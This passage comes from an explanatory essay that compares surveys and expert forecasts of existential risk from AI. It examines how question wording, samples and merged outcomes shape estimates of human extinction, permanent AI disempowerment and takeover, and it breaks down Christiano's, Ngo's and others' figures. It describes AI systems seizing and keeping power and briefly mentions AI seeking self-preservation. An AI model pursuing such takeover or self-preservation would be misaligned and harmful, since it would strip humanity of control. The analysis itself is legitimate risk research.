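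The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and suggested that administrative disempowerment might be especially hard to recover from or might not provoke a strong response. It also mentioned an opposite result from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study in which people worried about AI put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and sceptics put it at 0.12%. The worried group, which overlapped substantially with the experts in the other study, said that escalating warning shots that killed many people or did great damage would lower their probability of doom, mostly because people would take the danger more seriously.

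The difference may come from the wording or from the few people who happened to answer. The superforecasters' highest-rated question, with a ratio of 23.2, assumes that the world has already failed to respond well. That assumption removes most of the hopeful effect, so the high ratio doesn't show what a deadly accident would do if governments could still react.

All the ratios from McCaslin and colleagues are for extinction, again with the 5,000-survivor threshold. Nobody estimated the chance that a temporary loss of rights would turn into permanent AI rule over a living population. For someone who counts such rule as doom, the relevant ratio could be quite different, since systems that already control bank accounts, elections and movement would be closer to holding power permanently than to killing everyone.

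## How surveys word the question

The largest surveys of AI researchers put extinction and disempowerment into a single question, so researchers who expect very different outcomes can give the same answer.

### The AI Impacts series

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2016 it did not ask about disempowerment. It asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. The worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median of 5%. The other medians included 10% for a bad effect, 25% for a good one and 20% for an extremely good one.

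Extinction is only an example in that wording, so a permanent tyranny could also count. The item concerns how good the future is, regardless of who holds power, so a researcher who expected AI systems to rule forever and treat people well could have classed that future as "good".

In 2022 AI Impacts kept this item and added a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It repeated both in October 2023 with a much larger sample. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes that survey. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six top venues in 2022, and offered each participant $50. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. The researchers kept the invitations vague about the topic so that people with strong opinions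 on AI risk would not be especially likely to accept.

Each participant saw at most one of three wordings of the new question. All three had the same outcome.

| What might cause the outcome | Respondents in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

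The 2022 results for the first two wordings were almost the same as in the later survey, with medians of 5% and 10% and means of 15.7% and 20.5%, though only about 150 people answered each. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047, but their answers about extinction and disempowerment hardly changed.

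The means are far above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. For the first wording, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A journalist could truthfully report either that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% risk or that researchers put the risk at 16% on average.

The 2023 edition remains the usual benchmark. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used it to represent human experts. Researchers gave those answers three years ago, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

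### When one cause seems likelier than all causes together

AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment through loss of control or in other ways, such as deliberate misuse. The second wording covers only loss of control, so its probability should be no higher than the first's. Yet its median is twice as high and its mean is 3.2 percentage points higher.

No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody answered both versions. But chance differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap. The standard error of the difference between the means, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

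√(23² ÷ 1,321 + 26² ÷ 661) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

where 23 and 26 are the standard deviations of the answers. A gap 2.7 times the standard error would arise by chance less than once in a hundred surveys. The 2022 gap, although less certain on its own, was in the same direction.

A likely explanation is that naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. This can lead people to judge a detailed story more probable than a general statement that already includes it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. "Future AI advances" is abstract, while "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" suggests a specific way for things to go wrong.

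Some respondents may also have read the second wording as conditional. It mentions an inability to control advanced AI as though this were a fact, so a hurried reader could estimate only how likely that inability is to end in extinction. Someone who gives a 30% chance of losing control and a one-in-three chance of extinction or disempowerment if that happens should answer 10%, but would answer 33% under the conditional reading. Grace and colleagues did not test either explanation.

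The doubling of the median makes the difference between wordings look larger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their answers. Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. The highest share must belong to the second wording, the only one whose median reached 10%. The median therefore doubled with a difference of at most about ten percentage points in that share.

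Adding a 100-year deadline made little difference. This could mean that researchers expect nearly all the danger within a century, which would fit their forecast of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, or that they paid little attention to the deadline.

Answers to the new questions are also inconsistent with answers to the old item. The old item assumes that high-level machine intelligence arrives, and "extremely bad" could include more than extinction and disempowerment. Its probability should therefore be at least as high as the unconditional figure for those two outcomes, unless much of the danger comes from weaker AI. In 2023 its median of 5% fit this expectation, but its mean was only 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first of the new wordings. The answer format may explain this. The old item has researchers divide 100% among five outcomes, which reminds them that most of the outcomes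 are not disasters. The new questions give them an empty box, where some may write 50% to mean "I have no idea".

Grace and colleagues took the similar medians as a sign that most people who gave some probability to "extremely bad" had extinction or comparable disempowerment in mind. The difference between the means weakens that inference. Most participants answered both the old item and one of the new questions, and the data are public, so anyone could check how often individuals gave a lower figure where they logically should have given a higher one.

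Small changes in wording had much larger effects elsewhere in the survey. Researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates gave far lower estimates of existential risk from AI if they first saw examples of the odds of rare events. Answers to the different versions of the question were nearly six orders of magnitude apart. AI researchers might be less easily swayed because they are more used to small probabilities.

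Some people don't think researchers should be asked such questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Critics quoted there believe this focus distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They object to the choice of subject, so their objection would stand even if the survey had measured researchers' beliefs perfectly.

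### What respondents take disempowerment to mean

Because of the word "similarly", the AI Impacts question counts disempowerment only if it is about as permanent and severe as extinction. A world in which AI systems deprive people of land and energy would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether light-touch AI rule would, if people prospered but could not build a rival AI or expand into space. That outcome could be as permanent as extinction, but many respondents would not call it as severe. AI Impacts gave no examples, so respondents had to decide for themselves which outcomes counted.

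In February 2026, a survey asked leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, ahead of a summit they were attending, for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers made public, answers ranged widely, from 5% to 95%. Half gave between 14% and 50%, and the median was 25% and the mean 34%.

Several respondents explained what they had counted. One put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, which excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species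 that shared many of those values. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their time even now.

Suppose all respondents gave a 30% chance to a future in which AI systems govern forever and broadly respect human values. This future counts as "permanent human disempowerment" under the plain meaning of the phrase, but not under the second and third readings. Answers based on the plain meaning would therefore be 30 percentage points higher than the others, even if all respondents agreed about what will happen.

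The summit question also does not mention AI. One respondent expected most of the risk to come from later effects, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapsed. Such effects could raise the total even if AI systems never sought power. Quoting the median of 25% as the probability of an AI takeover therefore changes both the outcome and the cause.

### Two surveys about lost value

An earlier survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results* (Bensinger, 2021), asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been", without mentioning extinction or disempowerment. Bensinger sent the survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk in May 2021, and 44 replied. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff are known for their pessimism about AI.

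Respondents gave separate probabilities for two causes. The median was 20% and the mean about 30% for too little technical research on AI safety, and 30% and about 40% for AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them intended. Respondents could count a future in which everyone lives well but most of the universe's resources go to waste, so these figures are not forecasts of deaths.

Some people found the word "drastically" unclear. One respondent said the phrase could describe a future far better than the present that could have been better still, or one in which the world is destroyed. This person chose a compromise between the two readings and answered 20% to both questions. A commenter asked whether losing a tenth of the future's value would qualify. Bensinger thought it would, while others cited Ord's stricter definition. Bensinger had left the threshold vague because nearly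 all the value would be lost in many scenarios where AI goes wrong.

Another respondent answered 50% to the second question but explained that the wording might include worlds in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI. In those worlds, humanity could miss out on most of what was possible, and AI systems would in a sense have failed to deliver what people wanted. On the narrower reading that the respondent found most plausible, their answer was more like 15%.

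A second group of researchers surveyed a similar population at about the same time and received 75 replies. They used Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe and counted every case, including misuse, that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The median answer was 10% and the mean 23%, lower than in Bensinger's survey, although the broader range of causes should have made them higher.

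Their wording may have lowered the answers. As one of the survey's organizers suggested, some people probably took "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction despite the definition, and a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than a catastrophe. The second survey also had respondents choose from a list of probabilities, while Bensinger's let them write any number. The list began with 0.0001% and offered fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

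The samples differed too. At least five of Bensinger's 44 respondents worked at MIRI, and their mean answer to the second question was 80%. Only one person in the other survey named MIRI as their employer. Excluding the MIRI staff and everyone who gave no affiliation lowers Bensinger's mean from about 40% to 28%, fairly close to the other survey's 23%. The median falls only to 26%, still well above the other survey's 10%. The difference in samples therefore accounts for much of the gap between the means but little of the gap between the medians. Because the wording, answer format and sample all changed together, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the rest.

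### How much depends on who answers

The highest figures come from an audience at Harvard. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 attendees who completed a survey both before and after the talk. Soares gave the talk, and Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, moderated the discussion and raised counterarguments.

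They copied the first AI Impacts wording and added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer before the talk was 40–60%, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, was 50.5%. The researchers' mean in October 2023 was 16.2%.

The added assumption removes futures in which governments step in, so it should raise the estimate for anyone who thinks regulation would help. The answer format probably raised it further. Respondents chose from seven ranges, with "roughly a coin flip" in the middle. Someone whose estimate was 5%, the researchers' median, would have chosen 5–20%, which the calculation would have treated as 12.5%. But neither effect easily explains a difference of 34 percentage points. Most AI researchers would presumably not have come to an evening event with that title, and Kestin and Soares list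 self-selection among the likely reasons.

After the talk, the median moved to the 60–80% range and the mean to 56.9%. The same people answered the same question about an hour later, so wording and sampling don't explain the change. Some may have found the arguments convincing, and others may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

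Putting the same statement to different groups shows more clearly how much the sample matters. In 2023 many prominent scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". According to Kestin and Soares, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it that July, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 93% of the audience before the talk. The surveys took place up to three years apart, so opinions may also have changed. Someone who thinks the risk is small could still agree that it deserves priority, since by Gowers's calculation a 0.1% reduction in extinction risk is worth eight million lives.

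Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 participants from different professional groups to rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Despite its title, the survey reports no P(doom) for them. Average agreement that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI was 3.57 among engineers and researchers in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among AI safety researchers. The survey included no more than about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship for people entering that field, but the gap is very large for a five-point scale.

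Field suggests that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave participants a short passage to read. Most of the passages were about the dangers of advanced technology, but participants' opinions barely changed.

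Leaving "catastrophic" undefined also made the survey's answers harder to interpret. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. They may have thought the risks were smaller than often claimed but still worth attention, or they may have had different catastrophes in mind for each statement.

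Kauk used the first AI Impacts wording to question 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, twice the researchers' median, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk because language models learn from what people have written, including reports of these surveys. Counting the models as 241 more opinions would largely mean counting published human opinions again. Polls, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations.

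The table sets the main results side by side.

| Who answered | Outcome | Cause and other conditions | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 75 researchers on AI risk, 2021 | Existential catastrophe | AI, including misuse | 10% | 23% |
| 44 people working on AI risk, 2021 | Future drastically less valuable | AI systems not doing what people intended | 30% | about 40% |
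| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | AI advances, companies largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Language models, 2026 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | AI advances | 10% | 10.2% |

AI Impacts assigned its three wordings at random, so the differences between their results measure the effect of wording on similar people. The means range from 14.4% to 19.4%, a spread of five percentage points. The safety leaders' mean is about 20 points above the researchers' mean for the most similar question. Wording would need to have about four times the effect AI Impacts found to explain that gap alone, so most of the gap probably reflects who answered, along with the changes in AI between 2023 and 2026. The summit brought together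 people who had already chosen to devote their careers to existential risk, and one critic objected that the organizers had partly selected for guests who shared a particular set of views.

AI Impacts varied the cause and the deadline in its questions but always asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." It never asked a random group of respondents about extinction alone, so readers cannot tell from its data how much the disempowerment wording adds to the total. The effect might be small for researchers who expect AI either to kill everyone or to remain under control, and very large for those who expect most people to survive a takeover.

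### Whether AI will "destroy humanity"

Opinion polls usually ask the public whether something is likely, without asking for a probability. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults two such questions for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control.

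The 53% is a share of people, so it cannot be compared with the researchers' median probability of 5%. If every American put the risk at 5%, very few would call it likely and the poll would report a figure near zero, whereas if they all put it at 60%, the poll might report nearly 100%. "Destroy humanity" is also vague. Many people would take it to mean extinction, but some might include the collapse of civilization or a future in which people survive without anything they would call a human life.

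The poll does have one advantage over the AI Impacts question, since it separates loss of control from destruction. If the same adults answered both questions, at least 10% of them thought uncontrollable AI likely but the destruction of humanity unlikely:

63% − 53% = 10%

The true share could be higher, because some people may have expected AI to cause destruction while humans still controlled it, for instance in a war. The poll cannot show whether those 10% or more expected AI systems to rule permanently, people to regain control, or uncontrolled AI to do little harm.

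More recent polls have focused on what people want done. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This result combines two positions that the CBS headline separates. Neither result can be used as a probability of doom, since people may want slower progress because they fear for their jobs.

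### A question that would separate death from survival

A merged question gives the sum of two probabilities:

P(merged) = P(extinction) + P(disempowerment that people survive)

A researcher who answers 5% may assign all of that probability to extinction, none of it, or any share in between, so the answer gives only an upper limit on that person's probability of extinction. A larger sample would not help, because no respondent reports how the probability is divided.

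Subtracting a figure from another survey does not show how much of the researchers' 5% is for disempowerment that people survive. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction through AI by 2100, but the remaining 2% is not an estimate of survivable disempowerment, because different people gave the two figures. The same method gives an impossible result in the 2023 survey, where subtracting the 10% for loss of control from the 5% for all AI advances leaves a probability of minus 5% for everything else.

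Medians also do not add up in the way that probabilities do, even within one group. Suppose three people answer as follows:

| Person | Extinction | Disempowerment that people survive | Merged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Second | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Third | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 10% |

If a survey publishes only medians, a newspaper could report that the typical respondent sees a 10% risk of one outcome or the other, but no risk of either one individually. Means avoid this problem because the means for the two outcomes always add up to the mean for the merged question. Surveys that separate the outcomes should therefore publish means as well as medians, and preferably each person's answers too.

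The easiest improvement would be to keep the AI Impacts wording and add a follow-up: "If this outcome happened, what is the probability that it would be human extinction?" If every permanent takeover is severe enough to count, the imaginary forecaster in the first section would answer 18% to the original question and 28% to the follow-up. Multiplying the two gives 5% for extinction and leaves 13% for disempowerment that people survive. The results would still be comparable with those from 2022 and 2023. Kauk followed the same question with one about the most likely cause, to which 88% of the models' answers were loss of control, but did not ask whether anyone would survive.

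The follow-up would still not distinguish a takeover that kills 70% of people from one that kills nobody. A fuller question would set a date and a cause, then ask each person to divide 100% among outcomes that cannot overlap. It might read: "Which of these will have happened by the end of 2100 because of AI systems acting against human wishes?"

| Option | Are at least 5,000 people alive? | Who holds power? | Has the event killed more than 10% of people? |
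|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Any answer | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | AI systems, with less than a 1% chance that people ever regain it | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | AI systems, with less than a 1% chance that people ever regain it | No |
| 4 | Yes | People, or AI systems that people still have at least a 1% chance of replacing | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | People, or AI systems that people still have at least a 1% chance of replacing | No |

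Option 5 includes futures in which nothing goes wrong. Adding the probabilities of options 1 to 3 gives a figure for extinction or permanent AI rule, and adding those of options 1, 2 and 4 gives one for global catastrophe. The 1% threshold is arbitrary, but all respondents would use the same one. Survey writers who care about life under AI rule could also ask how well the survivors in options 2 and 3 would live.

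A list like this could also distort answers. People tend to give every option some probability, so a list with four disasters and one alternative may produce a higher total than a single question about disaster. The organizers could measure this by randomly assigning respondents to three groups. One would answer about extinction alone, one would answer the merged question with the same date and cause, and one would divide 100% among the five options. If the last group's total for options 1 to 3 were well above the merged group's answer, the list itself would probably be raising the figures. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the mention of disempowerment adds. AI Impacts could have learned this in 2023 by giving one of its three random groups a question about extinction alone.

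## Estimates that separate takeover from death

Some forecasters give separate figures for the outcomes that the large surveys merge. They estimate the probability of an AI takeover, then the probability that people would die on a given scale if it happened. A complete estimate also needs a third figure, for deaths on the same scale without a takeover, since a war fought with AI-designed weapons could kill billions while humans still held power. The figures combine like this:

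P(deaths) = P(takeover) × P(deaths | takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(deaths | no takeover)

The imaginary forecaster in the first section gave takeover 18%, and half of that was for takeovers that kill more than a tenth of humanity. In the other 82% of futures, the chance that AI systems kill that many people before humans regain control is about 5%. The total is 13%, as before:

0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.05 ≈ 13%

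The first product is 9% and the second is 4%, so most of this forecaster's risk of mass death comes from takeovers. Under the formula, the total must also lie between the two conditional probabilities. Someone who puts mass death at 60% given a takeover, 10% without one and 70% overall has therefore given inconsistent estimates.

### Christiano's figures from 2023

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, gave two figures on the podcast Bankless. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, quoted them as a "50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level and as a 10 to 20% chance of a takeover with many or most people dead. Christiano saw some people misinterpret the numbers, so he published a fuller list on LessWrong the same month.

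He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world and that people failed to build systems that share human values or care a lot about helping. He defined powerful AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most" people as more than half.

| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build, 7% from smarter systems that AI builds later |
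| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from takeover, 9% from mass death without takeover, 15% from other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

The "50-50 chance of doom" seems to correspond to the 46%, and the 10 to 20% figure to the 11%. A listener who took "doom" to mean that most people die would have thought Christiano's estimate was more than double its actual value. One commenter made the opposite mistake, believing that Christiano's figure for irreversible damage was closer to 20% than to 50%.

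The totals overlap, so adding the 22% to the 20% would count deadly takeovers twice. Subtraction gives a version in which each future appears only once:

| | Most people die | Most people survive |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% |
| No takeover, but the future is irreversibly damaged | 9% | 15% |
| No takeover and no irreversible damage | 0% | 54% |

Most people survive in 26 of the 46 percentage points of irreversible damage, or 57%. The table also yields the two conditional probabilities in the formula:

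P(most die | takeover) = 11 ÷ 22 = 50%

P(most die | no takeover) = 9 ÷ 78 ≈ 12%

The second of these matters for anyone who hopes to reduce deaths by preventing takeovers. Eliminating the risk of takeover would lower the chance that most people die from 20% to about 12%, not 9%, because the futures in which a takeover was prevented would still face war and terrorism, presumably to about the same degree as the others.

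The 50% is less certain than the division suggests because, as another commenter pointed out, the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% has no such limit. If a further 3% of futures contained a takeover that killed most people after those ten years, the conditional probability would be 14 ÷ 22, or 64%. Christiano said almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, but people could die long after losing power.

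The figures also don't show which takeovers are deadlier. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces a diagram by Michael Trazzi that shows how the probabilities flow between outcomes, with a warning that some of the flows are guesses. If all the later takeovers killed most people within the ten years, they would account for 7 of the 11 points, and takeovers by systems that humans build would have a 27% chance of causing mass death. If none of the later takeovers did, that chance would be 73%.

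Christiano's estimates take into account people's efforts to prevent disaster. With no effort to avoid a takeover, he would raise his 15% estimate for human-built systems to about 50%, though he found it hard to say what "no effort" would mean. He advised readers not to defer to any of the numbers. Only the 15% was even related to his job, and he had thought about the others in passing.

### A similar estimate with a different split

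The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Christiano with a rough estimate of his own. If people either solve alignment or lose the world to AI systems, he thought there was a 60% chance that they solve alignment first. He gave a 10% chance to existentially bad misuse, for instance of AI-designed weapons, and set aside 33% for futures that would not fit any of his categories. Ngo didn't write out the calculation, but this one reproduces his totals:

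Takeover: 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 24%

Misuse: 0.67 × 0.1 ≈ 7%

Fine: 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 36%

His probability of doom was 31%, the sum of his takeover and misuse figures. But in about half of the takeovers he pictured, many humans live reasonable lives, so he put the chance that everyone dies at 15 to 20%. Half of the takeover figure plus all of the misuse figure is 19%, which is within that range.

Ngo's "half" and Christiano's 50% are based on different ways of dividing takeovers. Christiano divided them by whether more than half of humanity dies, and Ngo by whether many people end up with reasonable lives. A takeover that killed five billion people and treated the remaining three billion well would count as deadly by Christiano's criterion but could count as good by Ngo's.

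Ngo noticed that many of his numbers were close to Christiano's and guessed that this mostly showed how little information such numbers contain. But they disagree about disasters without a takeover, to which Christiano gave 24% (9% plus 15%) and Ngo gave 7%, because he thinks the world is robust and would take active effort to derail. Ngo also set aside 33%. Rescaling the rest to 100% gives 36% for takeover, 10% for misuse and 54% for a future that turns out fine. Christiano's table also leaves 54% for futures without irreversible damage. On that reading, they agree about how likely things are to go wrong, but Ngo attributes more than three quarters of the danger to takeover and Christiano slightly less than half.

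*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) instead uses the record of comparable events. It lists human extinction and AI systems capturing the resources available to humanity as separate outcomes. Some of the underlying figures are risks over ten or fifty years, and others are risks per event, such as the creation of a new technology. A forecaster would have to convert them to a common period before putting them into the formula.

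### When 2.6% covers both outcomes

A low estimate can also leave takeover and death merged. In 2025 a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. The estimate has five steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% |
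| Current training methods fail to align them | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods fail too | 30% |
| No near miss leads people to shut the systems down | 40% |
| The systems are able to kill or otherwise disempower everyone | 80% |

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

The review elsewhere calls the same 2.6% a probability of extinction, but systems that disempowered everyone and killed nobody would also satisfy its last step. The figure is therefore best compared with Christiano's 22% for takeover, which is more than eight times as high, and not with his 11% or 20%. To estimate deaths, the reviewer would need a sixth step for the chance that most people die if a misaligned AI takes over. Using Christiano's 50% for that step, the chance of both takeover and most people dying would be 1.3%.

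The reviewer put the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%. If the two dangers don't overlap, the total is nearly 11%, and the 2.6% figure leaves out about three quarters of it. The reviewer found even 2.6% alarming. The review gives it as about one in forty, though a reply, *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, quotes a version that has one in fifty.

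### Later splits

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on the podcast Doom Debates that he put the probability of doom at about 12% and of extinction by 2050 at no less than 9%. A commenter on Christiano's post divided the second figure by the first and calculated that Buterin gave extinction by 2050 at least a 75% chance if doom occurs, which the commenter thought far too high. Christiano's figures imply at most a 43% chance of most people dying within ten years, given irreversible damage (20 ÷ 46), and extinction must be less likely than that. The commenter's own figures were 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050.

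This comparison assumes that Buterin's 9% covers only extinction that counts as AI doom. If it also includes extinction from an unrelated war or pandemic, the 75% is too high. The 2050 deadline tends to lower the 75%, because it excludes later extinctions.

In 2026 Levin, in *John Clark Levin’s Shortform*, argued that a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Levin gave 29% to extinction or a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo, 8% to a death toll between 1% and 99%, and 63% to one below 1%. He also said that about 89% of people would die in expectation given a takeover. That figure follows if the middle group loses half of humanity on average and every takeover belongs to the first two groups:

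(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ 89%

The calculation does not allow for a takeover that kills almost nobody. If 10 of the 63 points were such takeovers, expected deaths given a takeover would fall to about 70%, but the number of people Levin expects AI to kill would stay the same.

In a 2026 forum comment, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimated about a 35% chance of AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that, if a takeover happens, the chance of extinction is 25% and expected deaths are about half of humanity. For Shlegeris, these estimates imply roughly a 9% chance of extinction through takeover (35% × 25%). He gave no figure for mass death without a takeover, but called takeover the main reason he expects massive loss of life in the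 next decade.

| Forecaster | Wider outcome | Narrower outcome | Narrower ÷ wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover: 22% | Takeover kills most people within ten years of powerful AI: 11% | 50% |
| Ngo, 2023 | Takeover or disastrous misuse: 31% | Everyone dies: 15–20% | 48–65% |
| Buterin | Doom: 12% | Extinction by 2050: at least 9% | At least 75% |
| Commenter on Christiano's post | Doom: 60% | Extinction by 2050: 10% | 17% |
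| Levin, 2026 | AI kills more than 1% of people: 37% | Extinction or a tiny remnant: 29% | 78% |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | Takeover within ten years: 35% | Extinction after such a takeover: about 9% | 25% |

The last column ranges from 17% to 78%, partly because the definitions differ. Only Buterin and the commenter gave figures for the same pair of outcomes, and the commenter's 17% would presumably be higher without the 2050 deadline.

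Christiano has not repeated the full exercise. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, but gave no separate figure for deaths.

### Overlapping outcomes and rough numbers

A war might kill most people and leave the survivors too weak to stop AI systems from taking over. Christiano divided deaths by cause, so these would probably belong to his 9% for deaths from other causes. The formula divides futures by whether a takeover happens, so the same deaths would fall under takeover. If 2 of those 9 percentage points were of this kind, the chance of mass death given a takeover would rise from 50% to 59%. The 46% for irreversible damage would fall to 44%, because his sum would have counted those futures twice.

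Christiano's 46% total for irreversible damage also assumes that humanity never recovers from a disaster that kills most people. When a reader asked about this, he said that he had treated mass death without a takeover as nearly the same as extinction, and that he wasn't sure exactly what he thought. If humanity rebuilt after a third of those disasters, the total would drop to 43%.

These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the numbers. Christiano said readers should treat them as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Dividing one rough number by another increases the uncertainty. If the 11% and the 22% could each be a third too high or too low, the chance that most people die given a takeover could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. A forecaster who has a view about that chance should therefore state it directly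 instead of leaving readers to derive it.

Even rough separate estimates for takeover and death make it easier to see which number an argument should change. *Varieties of Doom* argues that people who stop believing in one kind of doom shift their anxiety to another, so discussion rarely changes anyone's mind. With separate estimates, evidence that AI systems would spare people lowers the probability of death given a takeover, but not the probability of takeover. Evidence that alignment is easy lowers the probability of takeover, and therefore the overall probability of death from one.

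Mass death without a takeover is hard to label. Christiano wouldn't describe a war during a period of rapid technological change as death "from AI", though he doubted that the distinction would comfort many people. So someone who asks him how likely AI is to kill most people could reasonably be told 11% or 20%, depending on whether the answer includes deaths without a takeover. One reader asked him for a short phrase that covered everything in the 46%, and another suggested "x-risk driven by explosive (technological) growth".

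Christiano said that the chance of everyone dying matters but hardly affects what he works on, because a world run by AI systems that care little about humans looks bad for humans either way. The split is more useful to a government deciding how much to spend on defences against engineered diseases, because those defences could reduce some of the 9% even if nobody solved alignment.

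## How many people would die after a takeover

Forecasters who give separate probabilities for AI takeover and extinction have to estimate how deadly a takeover would be, and published estimates differ widely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects a takeover to kill about half of humanity and puts the chance that it would cause extinction at 25%. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. A forecaster who puts the probability of takeover at 20% would therefore put the probability of extinction from takeover at 5% using Greenblatt's estimate, or nearly 20% using Yudkowsky and Soares's.

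Greenblatt published his reasoning in September 2025. He describes it as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, but he gives a number for almost every step, so critics can say which one they reject.

### What Greenblatt counts

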